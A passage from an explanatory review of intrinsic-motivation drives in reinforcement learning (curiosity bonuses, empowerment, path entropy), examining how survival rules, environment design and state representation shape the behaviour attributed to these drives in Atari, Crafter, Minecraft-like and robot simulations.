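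Without an end-of-episode signal, a curious agent treats death like any other event and avoids it only if what follows is boring. In practice the agents did avoid dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, where they could already predict what would happen. Suppose an agent gets 1 unit of reward per step in new territory and 0.1 in familiar territory, and needs 50 steps after each death to reach somewhere new. It then loses 45 units of reward each time it dies. This loss comes from the rule for restarting the game, since the drive contains nothing about death.

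We could test this explanation by restarting the game after each death in a level the agent has never seen. Dying would then show the agent something new, and the same drive might lead it to die as often as possible.

### What a curiosity bonus adds to a game score

The most direct way to show that a drive matters is to compare agents with and without it in the same game. Marc Bellemare and colleagues did this in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) with Montezuma's Revenge, a game of traps and locked doors in which points are rare. They added a bonus to the game score for rarely seen screens. An agent with the bonus explored 15 rooms and an agent without it explored two, a difference that came from the bonus because the game was the same.

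Results from one game may not hold for others, however, and researchers often compared a new bonus with older ones while also changing the learning algorithm or the length of training. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, removed these differences. They gave every agent the same learning algorithm and 200 million frames of play. Each agent received

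reward = game score + β × bonus

where β sets the strength of the bonus. These agents therefore had a task, unlike those of Burda and colleagues. The bonuses included one for rare screens, one for prediction error and random network distillation. The simplest competitor was ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes the action it currently thinks best but occasionally, with probability ε, takes a random one.

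In Montezuma's Revenge, agents using ε-greedy did poorly, while those using the other methods regularly reached 2,500 points and those given a bonus for rare screens reached 5,000. In the other five of the six hard games, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy, which scored clearly higher in Gravitar. In games where finding points is easy, the bonuses generally didn't help, and the one for rare screens lowered the score in all but one of them.

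Ali Taïga and colleagues also found that each method scored better than its inventors had reported, mostly because it was paired with a stronger learning algorithm. Some of the progress that earlier researchers credited to curiosity may therefore have come from better learning algorithms. The learning algorithm is thus a third possible cause, alongside the drive and the environment.

A small test by Burda and colleagues shows how uncertain such comparisons can be. They added a curiosity bonus in five games where points are rare. The average score rose in four games and fell in the fifth, Private Eye, from about 5,000 to about 3,000. In Venture, it rose from 0 to 416, with a standard error of 416. They had trained three agents, and if none of the three scores is negative, the standard error can equal the average only when two of them are zero, so one agent must have scored about 1,250.

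Later work has found a similar pattern. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2020) used 57 Atari games to compare two bonuses with a simple method that picks a random action and repeats it for a random number of steps. The bonuses often did better than the simple method in the hard games but much worse in the rest, while the simple method improved performance in the hard games with little or no loss elsewhere. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (2025) found that three kinds of bonus could hinder learning in an environment with frequent task rewards.

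These experiments measure points, so they cannot show whether an agent with a bonus behaved more naturally. But they count against a general claim that curiosity makes agents competent. Curiosity helps when an agent must go through unfamiliar places to reach rewards, but it can interfere when the rewards are already in view.

### Why staying alive pays

Terminal states give an agent a reason to survive under almost any drive. Suppose an agent earns an average reward r at each step of its life and nothing after it dies. With a discount factor γ, a life of T steps is worth

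r × (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

If r is positive, this value rises with T, so a longer life is always worth more. This holds whether r measures squared prediction error, the entropy of the agent's actions or empowerment, because none of these can be negative. An agent rewarded for any of them has a reason to avoid cliffs, lava and predators, if it can foresee the danger.

The sign of the reward matters. Suppose a curious agent earns 0.3 units of surprise per step, and a programmer subtracts 0.5 from every reward. If episodes never end, this changes nothing, because every course of action loses the same amount. But if the agent can die, it does best to die at once, because each further step gives it a reward of −0.2. Burda and colleagues point out that negative rewards make an agent end the episode as quickly as possible. Subtracting a constant from the reward can therefore make an agent seek death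 instead of avoiding it, even though it is still rewarded for surprise.

Jung and colleagues claim only that empowerment gives a natural measure of value for "a certain class" of control problems, typically those in which the aim is to keep a system going for as long as possible, such as balancing a pole. A fallen pole has no empowerment, so the measure already favours keeping the pole up, which is the task. Success on such problems is weak evidence that empowerment would produce sensible behaviour where survival is not the main difficulty.

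### Path entropy compared with a survival reward

For path entropy, we can work out exactly which part of the drive acts as a reward for survival. Take the version that counts only the entropy of the agent's actions. If n actions are available in state s, then

H(A | s) = ln n − D

where D measures how far the agent's choice is from an even choice among the n actions. D is zero when all of them are equally likely. The agent therefore earns ln n at every step and pays D whenever it favours some actions over others. After death n is 1, so it earns nothing.

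Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that without the ln n term, an agent that only minimises D chooses evenly among its actions and ignores terminal states, so it walks off a cliff as readily as along the edge. This is an exception to the rule that any drive rewards survival. It also shows that path-entropy agents are cautious because of the ln n term, which rewards being alive and grows slightly where more moves are available. The pressure to vary their behaviour comes from D.

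A good way to test what the drive adds is to compare the agent with a survival-reward control, which receives a reward of 1 for every step it is alive and 0 once it is dead. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues used this control in three of their experiments. They also made the control agent take occasional random actions, just often enough for its average lifespan to match that of the path-entropy agent.

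In one experiment, a mouse must fetch food while a cat chases it. The arena contains an obstacle and a home for the mouse that the cat cannot enter. The path-entropy mouse often teases the cat and then runs around the obstacle, drawing the cat away from the food. It circles clockwise and anticlockwise almost equally often. The survival-reward mouse also circles the obstacle, but up to 90 per cent of its turns are clockwise.

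Luring the cat away from the food, the trick that looks cleverest, therefore does not require path entropy, because a reward for staying alive also produces it with this map and this cat. Path entropy adds variety. An even choice between two directions has an entropy of 1 bit and a 90 to 10 split has 0.47 bits, so path entropy adds about half a bit per turn. This difference may partly reflect details of the program, because a mouse rewarded for staying alive gains nothing by alternating between two equally safe directions and may settle on one by accident.

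The second experiment used a cart and pole. The agent "died" if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the edge of its track. The survival-reward agent held the pole nearly upright, while the path-entropy agent swung it constantly from side to side, which the researchers call dancing. A simple survival reward is therefore enough to balance a pole, the feat that made the 2013 work on causal entropic forces famous. The dancing takes more than a survival reward, but it also depends on the environment. The researchers allowed wider angles than usual, and a tighter limit would leave the same drive less room to swing the pole.

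The third experiment used a simulated quadruped that died if its body touched the ground or rose too high. The path-entropy agent learned to stand and walk around, and sometimes jumped and spun. The survival-reward agent stayed alive about as long but made much shorter trips, and its speed was usually close to zero. When the researchers gave the path-entropy quadruped a limited supply of energy and put food some distance away, it went straight to the food and then wandered off in random directions.

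The four-rooms experiment described earlier used a different control, an agent rewarded for eating rather than for surviving. That agent had a reason to linger beside one food source even when full, so comparing it with the roaming path-entropy agent does not isolate what the path-entropy drive adds to survival. A third agent, which moved entirely at random, starved before it had seen much of the arena. This shows that the rooms and food do not produce competent behaviour by themselves.

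In all of these experiments, the extra variety follows closely from the definition of the drive, because the agent is rewarded for varying its actions. The more surprising behaviours, such as fetching food in time and outwitting a cat, arise when the agent has to stay alive in a demanding environment. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues largely agree. They call internal states such as energy, together with terminal states, "critical for generating interesting behaviors", and note that their agent walks at random in open space with few constraints.

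They also prove that another drive, active inference, can be equivalent to a survival reward. An active inference agent tries to bring about the states it expects or prefers. In their version, when nothing in the environment is random and the agent discounts an infinite future, it behaves exactly like an agent that earns 1 for being alive and 0 for being dead. A drive with a long formula may therefore produce the same behaviour as the simple survival-reward control.

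Agents with different drives can behave differently in the same environment. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) tested agents with three different drives in a 25-cell grid, where food came and went in two opposite corners. Each agent lost energy as it moved and died when it ran out. After the active-inference agent was adjusted to have about the same lifespan and randomness of action as the path-entropy agent, it travelled between the two food sources only 3.8 times per 1,000 steps, compared with 13.3 for the path-entropy agent. The empowerment agent also stayed near one source, but this may be because it looked only five steps ahead and the other source was eight steps away.

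All three agents found food and ate, because they would otherwise have died. They differed in how they spent the time between meals, so an agent's drive may be easiest to recognise when the environment puts little pressure on its behaviour.

### Bridges, caves and staircases

Building a bridge is harder to explain by survival alone. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) placed agents in a small world of blocks inspired by Minecraft. An agent could walk, pick up one block at a time and put it down elsewhere. Before each move, the program estimated the empowerment that each possible action would lead to. It simulated 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions and counted how many different positions the agent could reach. The agent then took the action with the highest count.

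In one test, a stream of deadly lava divided the world, and the agent started on the smaller side. Nearly all the agents immediately picked up a block of earth, placed it over the stream and crossed. Carrying a block gave the agent more options than being empty-handed, and placing it over the lava gave it even more, so the agent built a bridge without the program explicitly planning one. A bridge that doubles the number of positions the agent can reach raises empowerment by one bit.

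A survival reward would not explain the bridge. Blocks of earth held the lava in place, so an agent that stood still would have been safe, and going near the stream only added risk. The bridge is therefore better evidence of a drive than the balanced pole is. It does not show that only empowerment could have produced it, since an agent with a novelty drive might also have crossed to see the other side.

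The environment still contributed a great deal. It supplied loose blocks that stayed where the agent put them, even in mid-air, and a larger area beyond the stream. The agent also had an exact model of its world, so it never had to discover that lava kills. If the agent builds to reach more positions, it should have little reason to build when the area beyond the stream is only a single cell. We could test this by shrinking that area.

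In another test, lava spread across the ground. The agents built islands, dug caves and sealed them from above, or stopped the flow with dams and trenches. None died in about 50 trials, which is consistent with a true death rate of up to about 6 per cent. Salge and colleagues say that an ordinary agent with a large penalty for touching lava would probably avoid it too. They add that such an agent would respond only to the lava, whereas theirs also dug tunnels to regain its freedom of movement. They do not report running that comparison, so we do not know how many of the islands and dams a penalty alone would have produced.

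The agent's body mattered as well. Salge and colleagues put three kinds of agent, all driven by empowerment, into identical worlds. The first could climb up a single block, and it built staircases. The second could fly, and it dug out the middle of the world and destroyed the blocks, which were only in its way. The third could do neither and usually stayed where it was, because it could not get out of any hole it dug. Depending on which agent it showed, a video would suggest that empowerment makes agents build or that it makes them do nothing.

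### How easily a striking example turns up

If a behaviour depends on the environment, researchers who try enough environments will probably find it somewhere. Suppose a drive produces a striking behaviour in 5 per cent of environments. The chance that the behaviour appears in none of 20 independent environments is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so the chance of finding at least one example is about 64 per cent. The table gives the chance for other cases.

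| How often the behaviour occurs | 5 environments tried | 20 tried | 54 tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 1% of environments | 5% | 18% | 42% |
| In 5% of environments | 23% | 64% | 94% |
| In 20% of environments | 67% | 99% | over 99% |

The problem gets worse if researchers decide which behaviours are striking only after watching the agent. If they would count any of ten behaviours, such as play, tool use or building, and each occurs independently in 1 per cent of environments, they have an 87 per cent chance of seeing at least one example in 20 environments.

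A single example is therefore weak evidence of how common a behaviour is. Suppose the behaviour occurs in either half of all environments or one in twenty. A researcher who tries 20 environments will almost certainly find an example at the higher rate and has a 64 per cent chance of finding one at the lower rate, so finding one favours the higher rate by a factor of only 1.6. If the researcher had named one environment in advance and the behaviour had appeared there, the factor would be ten. If the researcher had reported all 20 results and the behaviour had appeared in ten, the factor would be more than ten million.

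Researchers can end up with favourable environments without being dishonest, because they naturally build environments in which they expect something interesting to happen and adjust them until it does. Nothing in the published work shows that Salge and colleagues or Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues discarded dull results. But their environments were not a random sample, so we cannot use their successes to estimate how often the drive produces interesting behaviour. Burda and colleagues gave readers more evidence by reporting results for all 48 Atari games, including the ones in which curiosity failed.

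Researchers can also choose an environment that makes a drive look foolish. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) designed a machine whose alarm will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and leaving a display on. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off the display, which shows digits that follow the agent's button presses and colours that change at random. The agent will notice the alarm if it rings, whichever option it chooses.

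Inspection is the more informative choice, because no finite period of silence can prove that the alarm will never ring. Yet agents that maximise surprise or empowerment skip it, and so do agents that maximise a bonus for rare observations over at least 64 steps. The empowerment agent skips it because the working display gives it one bit of control at every second step, an average of half a bit per step, while the inspected machine gives it none. An agent that maximises information gain does inspect, as long as it discounts the future.

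This machine shows that seeking novelty or control can differ from learning what is worth knowing. But Viteri and colleagues built it to separate the two, so we can't use it to estimate how often such drives fail, just as we can't use the lava stream to estimate how often they succeed. They also set a good example by reporting that an earlier benchmark of theirs failed a test they had specified in advance, and that the new methods never beat the existing method they were meant to improve on.

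### Animals live in structured worlds too

A defender of these demonstrations can reply that the same objection applies to animals. A beaver builds dams only where there are streams and trees, and a child learns in a home that adults have arranged. Hunger and death shape everything an animal does, yet we still call it curious or playful. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* notes that nature gives organisms no reward function, so evolution must have produced some kind of intrinsic preferences. It also considers adding constraints, such as limited energy, to artificial worlds to help intrinsically motivated agents develop. On this view, energy and terminal states are realistic features that earlier simulations lacked.

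This is a good reply to anyone who thinks behaviour counts as natural only if it comes from the drive alone, since no behaviour does. It also supports the modest claim that a given drive produces a given behaviour in a given kind of world. *Causal Entropic Forces* and the later experiments can be valuable evidence for such claims.

The comparison with animals also shows why the claim has to specify the kind of environment. Salge and colleagues distinguish the immediate cause of a behaviour, such as curiosity, from its evolutionary cause, which is that curiosity helped earlier generations survive and reproduce. A drive can be useful on average and still do harm when circumstances change. Newly hatched sea turtles, for instance, crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon. The same drive that leads them to the sea on a dark beach can lead them into traffic near a lit road.

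Over many generations, natural selection fitted the turtles' drive to dark beaches. In the simulations, researchers did the fitting when they chose the map, the food and the rule for dying. An animal's curiosity therefore has a long record of working in the animal's surroundings, whereas an artificial agent's record covers only the environments where it has been tested. Every animal also has a terminal state, death, but a program that can be restarted from a saved copy has one only if its designers put it there.

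To test whether a drive produces animal-like behaviour, researchers can change the drive while keeping the body and environment fixed. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* does this with 20 drives in a realistic simulated fly. If all 20 produced the same flylike movements, the body and environment would explain them. If only a few did, the drive would explain more of the behaviour.

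## How the choice of state representation changes behaviour

After researchers fix the drive, the body and the environment, they still have to choose the variables from which the program computes the drive. This state representation may include everything the agent observes or only a few numbers, and it determines which differences between situations can affect the drive. Treating two different situations as the same can change where the agent goes, but renaming situations changes nothing because information measures depend only on probabilities.

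### A grid with a lamp in the corner

Suppose the agent on the 25-cell grid senses only its column. It can't detect moves up or down, so the top and bottom walls no longer affect its empowerment. Over two steps, the agent can reach five columns from the middle one (2.32 bits), four from the columns beside it (2 bits) and three from the outer ones (1.58 bits). An agent that maximises potential empowerment walks to the middle column, but it has no reason to prefer the centre of the grid to the top cell of that column.

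Now the agent senses its full position again, and one corner has a lamp. In that corner, the agent can set the lamp to any of four colours instead of moving. In one step it can end up in the corner with any of the four colours, or in either neighbouring cell with the colour unchanged. These six outcomes give the corner 2.58 bits, more than the centre's 2.32 bits from five outcomes. If the program leaves the lamp out of the representation, the four colours count as one outcome, so the corner drops to 1.58 bits and the centre scores higher.

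| What the program counts | Corner with the lamp | Centre | Higher empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 1.58 bits (3 outcomes) | 2.32 (5) | Centre |
| Position, and whether the colour is warm or cool | 2.00 (4) | 2.32 (5) | Centre |
| Position and exact colour | 2.58 (6) | 2.32 (5) | Corner |

The agent can change the lamp in all three cases, and the formula for the drive is the same. Merging outcomes never raises a state's empowerment, but it can lower one state's empowerment more than another's and so reverse their order. Over one step the centre ties with the eight other inner cells, but the reversal also occurs over two steps, where there is no tie. Over two steps, the corner has 15 outcomes and the centre has 13 if the exact colour counts, but the corner has only 6 and the centre still has 13 if the lamp doesn't count.

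To reach the lamp from the centre, the agent has to cross a cell on the edge, where its one-step empowerment is only 2 bits. The detour gives a higher total if the agent sums its future empowerment with a discount factor above about 0.55.

Klyubin and colleagues found a similar effect in 2005 when they computed empowerment five steps ahead for an agent on a grid with a box in the middle. An agent that could push the box and sense its position had the most empowerment close to the box, because different routes to the same cell left the box in different places. When the agent could push the box but not sense it, empowerment was the same everywhere. A box that the agent could not push blocked its movement, which lowered empowerment nearby whether or not the agent could sense the box.

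Salge, Glackin and Polani, who review this experiment, suggest using the effect deliberately. For example, a designer could make an agent concentrate on changing its location by computing its empowerment from a location sensor alone. This could be useful, but the designer would be steering the agent, even without rewarding any particular location.

Salge, Glackin and Polani also warn against sensing too much. If the grid agent's sensors recorded every move it had made, each of the 25 possible two-move sequences would count as a separate outcome from every cell. Empowerment would be 4.64 bits in both the corner and the centre, so maximising it would not favour any cell. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because beings who know everything and can do everything have no reason to prefer one situation to another.

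The representation also affects an agent's empowerment before it acts. Suppose one button turns a light on and another turns it off, but a switch swaps the buttons half the time. An agent that senses the switch has one bit of empowerment. For an agent that doesn't, either button turns the light on half the time, so its empowerment is zero, even though the buttons work the same way for both agents.

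### Two policies and a classifier

The agent that built a "house" in Crafter shows how much the representation matters in larger environments. Ji, Lin and colleagues trained it by combining its two policies, one for gathering options and one for using them, with a classifier.

The policy that uses options carries out skills, each with a label z that the program draws at random. The classifier then receives the state s₀ in which the skill began and a state s₊ that the agent reached later, and estimates which label the policy was following. The skill policy's reward is

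reward = log [q(z | s₀, s₊) / p(z)]

where p(z) is the probability of the label before the classifier sees the outcome, and q is the probability it gives to the correct label afterwards. With four equally likely labels, a classifier that always identifies the right one yields log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and one that can only guess yields zero. The skill policy therefore learns to make each label lead to a recognisably different outcome.

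On average, this reward is a lower bound on the empowerment of the starting state. The program averages the expected reward over eight random labels and gives the result as a reward to the other policy, which we call the positioning policy. This policy acts for the first 100 steps of each training episode and learns to go to states from which the skills lead to many distinguishable outcomes.

The designers set the state representation by choosing the classifier's input. Both policies can use everything the agent observes, but a change that does not affect the classifier's input produces no reward.

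### The ant, the centre and the ball

Ji, Lin and colleagues put a simulated four-legged robot, known as an ant, in a walled arena with a ball. When the classifier received all 42 variables, including the ant's joint angles and the positions of the ant and the ball, the positioning policy moved the ant to the central region and kept it there. The skills then spread out across the arena. When the classifier received only the ball's two coordinates, the positioning policy moved the ant to the ball, and the skills made it kick the ball in different directions.

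This resembles the lamp example with a body and physics added, but the two versions also had different starting layouts, which makes the comparison less clean. In the 42-variable version, the ant started in the top right of the arena, and the ball lay 1.5 metres beyond the centre. In the ball version, the ball started at the centre, and the ant had only the last fifth of the way left to walk. Both ants therefore headed for roughly the same place, and the skills differed most clearly in what they did next. A better test would use one starting layout for both versions, with the ball well away from the centre.

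In a third environment, a robot gripper shared a table with three blocks, and the classifier received only the blocks' nine coordinates. The blocks stood in a corner of the play area and made it attractive, as the lamp had done with its corner. The gripper moved in behind the blocks and stayed there, and its skills knocked the blocks in different directions.

The method used to estimate empowerment can affect behaviour as much as the choice of variables. The researchers also tried two older methods with the same variables. Neither reliably took the ant to the centre or the ball, and in the 42-variable version the ants barely moved. However, complete code for the older methods was not public, so the researchers wrote their own versions, which may explain some of the failures.

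### Twelve numbers in Crafter

In Crafter, the agent receives 1,345 numbers describing its surroundings and its own condition, and it can take 17 actions. The classifier received only 12 of these numbers, which describe what the agent is carrying. The researchers left out health, hunger and thirst because they did not want the agent to seek control over them. An agent that did so might, for instance, learn a skill that lowers its own health, since being able to choose between good and bad health is a form of control.

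Representing the state as 12 inventory numbers is sensible, but it is a human judgement about what is worth controlling, and it makes the results less surprising. An agent that can earn reward only through changes in its inventory has to collect, make or use things. Ji, Lin and colleagues list gathering resources and using tools among the behaviours that emerge from empowerment, but in this experiment those behaviours follow largely from the choice of state representation.

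The agent unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements in a typical episode. These are milestones such as collecting wood, making a stone pickaxe or defeating a zombie. Sixteen of them involve collecting, making or placing an item, which changes the inventory directly, so the score favours an agent whose drive counts the inventory. The researchers note that an agent rewarded only for survival doesn't learn the more complex crafting, which suggests that crafting is not just a way to stay alive. They could test whether the crafting comes from empowerment or from the inventory by giving a novelty drive the same 12 numbers. If that agent also crafted tools, the inventory would be the better explanation.

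The amount of training is unclear. The main text gives one billion steps of play, but the table of settings lists two billion for each seed. According to the table, the program also changed its reward gradually until step 1.6 billion, which would be impossible in a run of one billion. The program also copied states of the game and tried out further skills from the copies, which added 0.9 simulated steps for every step of play. A run of two billion steps therefore needed about 3.8 billion simulated steps. The researchers compare their result with about 5.5 achievements for the best earlier method "with the same training", and whether that comparison is fair depends on how they counted the steps. The copying would also be a problem on a real robot, because nobody can copy the state of the physical world.

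The shelters are harder to interpret than the achievements. The researchers report that the agent learned early in training to build a house of plants and crafting tables at night, when enemies appear. The map isn't part of the classifier's input, so the agent gets no direct reward for having walls around it. The walls could still help indirectly by keeping enemies out, since the agent has to be alive to control anything. But planting a sapling or placing a table also changes the inventory, so an agent that used up its items in one spot might enclose itself by accident. We could separate these explanations by making the enemies harmless. If the agent kept building, protection would not be the reason.

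The main picture of a house comes from one seed. The paper also shows structures from the other four seeds, which is some evidence that building is not a fluke of one run. But the caption describes each picture as "a selected rollout", and the paper does not report how many episodes contain a shelter. The pictures could come from an agent that builds a shelter in every episode or in only one episode out of a hundred.

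### Better behaviour with worse estimates

If the agent crafts tools because it is maximising empowerment, we would expect versions that estimate empowerment better to behave better. In several comparisons in the same paper, the versions with better estimates behaved worse.

One concerns how the program calculates the reward. The classifier gives a raw score for how well a label matches a change in the state. To get the log ratio above, the program has to subtract a term that reflects how well other labels match the same change. If the correct label and all the others score 5, the raw reward is 5 but the normalised reward is zero, because the outcome gives no information about the label.

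The researchers used the raw score for the first 30 per cent of training, because it encourages exploration, and then phased in the subtraction. A version that kept the raw score throughout unlocked more than nine achievements, the highest count of all, although its values no longer estimated empowerment. A version that used the normalised score throughout, as the definition requires, unlocked far fewer.

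The form of the classifier also affects behaviour. The standard classifier encodes the starting state and the later state separately and uses only the difference between the two codes, so a skill is easy to recognise only if it keeps moving the agent in one direction through the space of codes. A more flexible classifier, which could compare the two states in any way, produced higher empowerment estimates for the ant with 42 variables, but the ant ended farther from the centre and covered less ground. In the ball version, the flexible classifier's skills barely moved the ball, which visited 280 of the arena's 576 square metres during training, compared with 539 under the standard classifier.

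The researchers also varied the examples the classifier learned from. A conditional classifier learns only from the state in which a skill began, as the definition of empowerment requires. A joint classifier can treat any state along the way as the start, which gives it more varied examples. The table summarises how these versions differed from the standard ones.

| Version | Empowerment estimate | Behaviour |
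|---|---|---|
| Crafter, standard (conditional) | Rises steadily | 7 to 8 achievements |
| Crafter, raw score throughout | No longer an estimate of empowerment | Over 9 achievements |
| Crafter, normalised score throughout | Lower | Far fewer achievements |
| Crafter, joint classifier | Collapses | Many achievements |
| Ant with 42 variables, flexible classifier | Higher | Covers less ground, ends far from the centre |
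| Ant with 42 variables, conditional classifier | High | Hardly moves |

We can't infer from a high achievement count that an agent is maximising empowerment, because the most accomplished Crafter agent was not maximising an estimate of empowerment by the end of its training. Empowerment may still be relevant. In the standard Crafter agent, the estimate and the number of achievements rose together, and using the normalised score throughout lowered both. The researchers point out that estimates from different versions are not directly comparable, and they trained only three seeds of each alternative, which leaves wide uncertainty.

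The researchers used the joint classifier for the ant and the conditional one for Crafter because each worked better in that environment. For the ant, they judged this partly by whether it ended up near the centre. That is a reasonable way to check an estimate, since theory predicts that the centre is highly empowered. But once researchers have used the ant's destination to choose their method, its arrival there is no longer independent evidence of where empowerment leads.

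### Why empowerment can be unlimited

The ant that hardly moves but scores highly illustrates a general problem with continuous variables. Suppose an agent can put a pointer anywhere on a line one metre long. If its sensor reads the position to the nearest millimetre, the agent has about 1,000 distinguishable outcomes, or 10 bits of empowerment. A sensor that reads to the nearest thousandth of a millimetre gives about 20 bits. Each tenfold improvement in resolution adds 3.3 bits, so with perfect control and a perfect sensor, empowerment is infinite.

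Very small movements can therefore count for more than large ones. An ant that could choose any square metre of its arena would have log₂ 576 = 9.2 bits of control over its position. An ant that stood still and moved one leg through a single degree, with a sensor accurate to a thousandth of a degree, would have log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. The formula gives no extra weight to larger movements.

This helps explain why, as Ji, Levine and colleagues proved, high empowerment in a continuous world need not prepare an agent for later tasks. Most of the bits may describe differences that don't matter for those tasks.

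To limit the problem, Ji, Lin and colleagues add random noise to the variables while training the classifier, so that changes much smaller than the noise are hard to recognise. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 for the ant and 0.01 for the blocks. They add none in Crafter, where item counts are whole numbers.

The amount of noise and the units of measurement also affect which differences count. If a program adds the same noise to every variable, recording a joint angle in degrees instead of radians makes each movement 57 times larger relative to the noise. That can add nearly 6 bits of apparent control per joint without changing what the ant can do.

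### What can surprise a curious agent

Curiosity depends on the representation too. Programs often compute prediction error on an encoding φ of the observations instead of the observations themselves:

reward = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

Here f predicts the encoding of the next observation x′ from the current observation x and the action a, so a change that the encoding leaves out cannot cause a prediction error.

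Burda and colleagues wanted an encoding that was compact, kept the important information and did not change during training. None of the four they compared was certain to have all three properties.

| Encoding | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Uses the raw image | Poor in every environment compared |
| Variational autoencoder | A network learns to compress images so that it can rebuild them | No better than the next two, and somewhat unstable |
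| Random features | A network with fixed random weights transforms the image | Beat a random player in 70% of 48 Atari games |
| Inverse dynamics | A network learns to tell from two successive images which action the agent took | Beat a random player in 75% |

When a curious agent's state is represented as pixels, many small, irrelevant details can dominate the prediction error. The agent plays badly, even though it uses the same formula for curiosity as the successful agents. A researcher who had tried only pixels might have concluded that curiosity doesn't lead to competent play.

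The choice between the two best encodings mattered less in Atari games. Inverse dynamics beat random features in 55 per cent of the 48 games, a result that chance would produce about one time in three if the two were equally good. The difference was clearer in Super Mario Bros. Agents trained on the first level learned the second faster with either encoding. On the third level, which has a night-time colour scheme, only inverse dynamics still gave them an advantage.

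However, an inverse dynamics encoding keeps the features that help to identify the agent's own action, so it may leave out important things that the agent cannot immediately affect. For example, a robot with this encoding might be curious about a door it can open but ignore an approaching car.

Novelty drives depend on the same kind of choice. Novelty search, Lehman and Stanley's evolutionary method, summarises each robot's behaviour in a few numbers, called a behaviour descriptor, and favours robots whose descriptors are far from those of earlier robots. In a maze, the descriptor might be the robot's finishing position, in which case evolution favours robots that reach new places, and one may eventually find the exit. If the descriptor is the total distance travelled, a robot that only circles its starting point counts as highly novel when it travels much farther than earlier robots.

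In 2011, Steijn Kistemaker and Shimon Whiteson found that the success of novelty search depended on how the program described a robot's behaviour. They tested this in artificial problems and in mazes where heading straight for the goal leads to a dead end. Researchers who use curiosity or empowerment to score people's play have to make a similar choice, because they must first decide how to simplify the state of the game.

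### The pet and the fence

The representation can also determine whether an agent appears to care about others. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues placed a path-entropy agent and its "pet", which moved at random, on a five-by-five grid. A fence could close off the middle column to the pet. The agent could walk through the fence and could open or close it with a lever in one corner. Neither needed food or could die.

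The agent's behaviour depended on β, the weight on the next state's unpredictability in its drive. With β = 0, the fence was open about half the time, and the pet stayed mostly on the side where it started. With β = 1, the agent left the fence open nearly all the time, so the pet could wander everywhere. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, because the agent gives up some variety in its own actions, such as working the lever, while the pet gains freedom.

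The agent opens the fence because the pet's location is part of the agent's state. A pet that roams the whole grid makes the next state harder to predict. If we assume the pet chooses evenly among the cells it can enter, including its current one, its next position has an average entropy of about 2.8 bits with the fence open and 2.4 bits with the fence closed. With β = 1, the agent gains about 0.4 bits per step from an open fence.

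If we removed the pet's location from the state, everything left would respond predictably to the agent's actions, so the entropy of the next state would be zero and β would have no effect. The agent would treat the fence as it did with β = 0, although the pet would be just as confined.

The drive doesn't depend on the pet's welfare. The agent would open the fence for a ball that rolled about at random. It would gain nothing by opening the fence for a pet that always took the same route to its favourite spot, since a predictable pet adds no entropy. We could test both cases. If the agent frees the ball and ignores the predictable pet, calling the agent's behaviour "altruism" leads us to expect the wrong behaviour.

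### Every creature has particular senses

A defender of these experiments can reply that no animal responds to everything. A tick waiting on a blade of grass reacts to warmth and the smell of skin, and ignores almost everything else. Klyubin and colleagues built this idea into empowerment, which measures control only through what the agent can perceive. On this view, the state representation is part of the hypothesis, just as eyes and legs are part of an animal. Similarly, a theory of bats isn't wrong just because it would make false predictions about an animal that can't hear.

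Researchers can also choose an agent's senses without considering the behaviour they hope to see. Klyubin and colleagues let simulated evolution place sensors for an agent on a grid where a marker substance was strongest at its source. Evolution favoured arrangements that gave the agent more empowerment, after subtracting a small penalty for each sensor. The evolved sensors roughly located the source in two dimensions when the agent started nearby, but indicated only its direction when the agent started far away.

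The reply works well for the agent with the box, which could not sense the box in some versions, but less well for the ant. Both ants observed all 42 variables and could use them to walk, but in one version the researchers decided that only the ball would count. In Crafter, the agent observed its own health, but this did not count either. These choices are more like deciding what an animal should care about than giving it a particular set of senses. They also give researchers a lot of freedom, since 42 variables can be included or left out in more than four trillion combinations.

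Animals also care about some of the things they sense more than others, so we can accept selective representations as long as we state the claim accurately. "An ant that maximises empowerment over the ball's position goes to the ball" is a clear hypothesis that predicts where the ant will go if we move the ball. "Empowerment makes ants play football" is not supported, because the same drive with all 42 variables did not produce that behaviour. The ants, the gripper and the box-pushing agent all went to places from which they could affect the variables the researchers had chosen, so we need to know those variables to predict where each agent would go.

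### Learning what to represent

An agent might also learn for itself which distinctions to make. *What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026) proposes a drive called representational empowerment. It measures how much an agent can control its future model of the world, rather than its future sensations, by changing its current model, for example by adding or removing a concept. In practice, Dai and colleagues compare models by the goals that an agent can achieve with them.

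An experiment tested the idea with a game about flasks whose temperature, colour and weight affect one another. At each step, players chose how finely to observe the flasks and which property to change. Finer observations distinguished more values but were noisier. The 70 players chose the medium level 43 per cent of the time, the fine level 38 per cent and the coarse level 19 per cent. Representational empowerment predicted these choices better than ordinary empowerment or information gain did. Players who used the medium level more achieved more goals, but this explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in goals achieved.

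In simulations of the same game, an agent using ordinary empowerment chose the finest observations in every condition, because the score grows with the number of values the agent can tell apart. This is the pointer problem again, so we can't rely on ordinary empowerment to select the variables it is calculated from. An agent using representational empowerment chose medium observations on 63 per cent of steps when those were the most reliable, and fine observations on 97 per cent of steps when those were the most reliable. When coarse observations were the most reliable, it still chose fine ones on 91 per cent of steps if it had 1,000 attempts, which was enough to average out the noise. With only 20 attempts, it chose coarse observations on 59 per cent of steps.

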